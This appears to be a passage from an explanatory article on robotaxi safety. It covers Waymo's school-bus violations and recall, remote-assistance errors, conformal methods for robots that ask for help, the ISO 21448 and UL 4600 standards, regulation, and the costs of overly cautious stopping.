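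Seven companies told Senator Edward Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this assurance. One case cannot show how often the software rejects bad advice, but it shows that the safeguard can fail when the advice concerns the very fact the car is unsure about. A car has much less basis for rejecting an answer about what a flashing light means than for rejecting an instruction to drive into a wall it has measured.

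### A recall that did not end the violations

Waymo had already recalled 3,067 driving systems in December 2025 for a different fault involving school buses. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, its cars have features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others intended to do. After that, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus moved off because the software treated them as being in its way.

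This cause is more specific than a general expectation that traffic will soon start moving. The error began with a prediction about the bus, and the software then prioritised getting out of the way over staying still. A prior may have contributed to the prediction, since a car near a bus is often in its way, but the filing does not specify what evidence the software used. The features had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, so the earlier mileage was a poor predictor of how the new release would behave.

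Waymo installed its correction between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving in Austin at pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) reproduces the email. *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* (Koopman) reports that Waymo refused the district's request.

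The violations continued. The NTSB is also examining an incident on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that it is examining one on 25 March. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. The query may lead to a wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. Some of the later incidents may have had other causes, as the one on 12 January apparently did.

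Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Koopman notes that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a violation.

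Koopman also roughly estimated that Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers did. Human drivers do not always stop either, since the other five vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and Koopman expected its final report 12 to 24 months after the inquiry began.

### Robots that ask for help

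A kitchen robot can wait for an answer more easily than a car in traffic can, but it has to know when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called KnowNo, in which a language model lists several possible next actions and gives each a probability. If more than one is plausible, the robot asks a person to choose. For example, a robot that is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and sees a metal bowl and a plastic one, should ask which bowl to use.

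KnowNo uses conformal calibration, the method that also sets alarm thresholds for robot monitors, to set how probable an action must be to count as "plausible". With 99 calibration tasks, the threshold could be the 15th lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action. In a new task of the same kind, the correct action's probability will then reach the threshold at least 85% of the time.

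If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both bowls are plausible choices, so the robot asks for help. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.05, it acts alone. Ren and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on physical robots, and it reached the chosen success rates with less human help than the methods they compared it with.

The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly, which the remote agent in Austin did not do. It also requires new tasks to resemble the calibration tasks. The robot arms that reached for whatever object stood in the usual place would be a difficult case for any such method. A model strongly biased toward the usual action may give the wrong action a probability of 0.95, and the robot would then act without asking for help.

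In a later paper, *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac gave the language model examples of reasoning about which plans were safe and matched the user's request. Combined with conformal calibration, these examples reduced unnecessary questions while keeping the success guarantee. They help the model recognise when an instruction is truly ambiguous, but people have to choose the plans the examples are based on.

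*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) updates the robot's uncertainty during use. Each time a person corrects the robot, the method compares the correction with the robot's prediction and widens the range of uncertainty if the prediction was too confident. In simulation and on a physical arm, the robot asked for more help when the person began doing the task differently, and so learned the new behaviour faster. This addresses the weakness of a fixed threshold, but only after someone has noticed and corrected an error. Waiting for a correction is acceptable when a robot puts a cup on the wrong shelf, but a car may not have the chance to try again after an error.

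### What standards ask about unknown scenarios

Two voluntary standards deal with hazards that developers have not thought of. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that a system can cause when nothing in it has broken, such as when a camera system works as built but misreads a trailer. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the system operates. They must also search for unknown ones, through varied tests and driving on real roads, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

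That argument is hard to make statistically. If a type of event never occurs in N miles, its true rate is below about 3/N per mile, with 95% confidence. After a million miles without a hazardous surprise, the true rate could therefore still be almost three per million miles. Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week in February 2026, so at that rate it would have about 12 surprises a week. The calculation also assumes that the software and the conditions stay the same, which was not true for school buses after the August 2025 release.

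UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author, requires a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Developers must consider a long list of hazards, acknowledge that the list is incomplete, and monitor indicators in service that would reveal a false claim. The standard does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark. If a safety case claims that the cars remain stopped for school buses, for example, each recorded violation is evidence against that claim, even if nobody was hurt, and the developer has to correct the argument as well as the software.

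Both standards leave the developer to choose how a car responds to a wall across a motorway, but require the developer to explain why that response is safe and what evidence would show otherwise. The quality of the result depends heavily on who checks the explanation.

### What regulators require

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted international rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must have audited safety management, use credible tests, show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and report on its performance after release (UN News, 2026). The rules for approving vehicles are now UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs). The minutes of an earlier meeting, also on GlobalAutoRegs, describe the drafts as relying more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. That approach suits unknown scenarios, because nobody can write tests for them in advance,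 but it makes the auditor's job difficult.

China was moving a mandatory national standard through approval in July 2026, according to *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026). The standard would cover cars that drive themselves under set conditions, with or without a person ready to take over.

The United States has no equivalent national requirement. FMVSS 127 covers only emergency braking. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said the agency was still creating performance requirements for automated vehicles while relying on guidance and enforcement (quoted in Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). US regulators therefore mostly act after a failure, through investigations and recalls. Koopman has proposed basic federal tests for school buses, red lights and railway crossings. Such tests would catch a software release that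 no longer follows a known rule, but they would not prove that a car can handle surprises.

No federal standard covers remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A bill in Washington, DC, would let the city limit remote operators' hours, set the ratio of operators to vehicles and require a driving licence (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). Limits on hours and workload could reduce mistakes, but none of these measures would require a company to measure how often its agents answer wrongly. That error rate is needed to set how much a car should rely on their answers.

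### What caution costs

A car that stops hard for each doubtful object can cause a collision and would move much of the risk to the people behind it. Suppose another car is following 15 metres behind, both are travelling at 15 m/s, and the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car stops at 7 m/s² and the follower brakes just as hard after reacting, the follower needs a gap of 22.5 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the front car at about 10 m/s. If the front car instead slows gently to 11 m/s and the follower then brakes equally gently, the gap shrinks by 6 metres, leaving 9 metres. Early, gentle braking reduces the risk but still annoys other drivers, and some may overtake dangerously.

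Frequent alarms also make the people who answer them less alert. If only one request in 100 concerns a real hazard, an agent who always answers that there is no hazard will be right 99% of the time. In laboratory studies, people miss more hazards when hazards are rare. This probably applies to remote agents too, although nobody has shown that it played a part in Austin. Airport security services deal with a similar problem by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. A robotaxi company could mix requests with known answers into the real ones, which would keep agents alert and measure their error rate.

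Blocked roads are the most visible drawback. On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the outage contributed to gridlock. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked a remote agent for confirmation first, and a surge in requests delayed the answers, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Stanford CIS pointed out that some stopped robotaxis blocked others, so one car could have to be moved before another.

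When many vehicles meet the same surprise at once, their requests easily overwhelm the human agents who help them. In a hypothetical example, 70 agents who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 140 a minute. If 500 cars each send a request every three minutes, about 167 arrive per minute. After ten minutes, about 270 requests are waiting, and a new one takes about two minutes to reach an agent. A team large enough to handle unrelated problems can therefore be too small in a blackout, and an earthquake could also damage the phone network. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal, argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

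Stopped robotaxis can also delay ambulances and fire engines. Texas introduced licensing and emergency-plan requirements after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A stop that is safe for the car and its passengers may therefore harm someone elsewhere who is waiting for help, and a crash record would not show that harm.

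During the blackout, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company then announced an update that would let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer requests for help would have kept traffic moving that night, but would also have meant fewer checks. Whether that is better overall depends on how often an agent's answer prevents a mistake and how often it causes one. Waymo has published neither figure, and all seven companies that Markey questioned declined to disclose even how often their vehicles ask for help.
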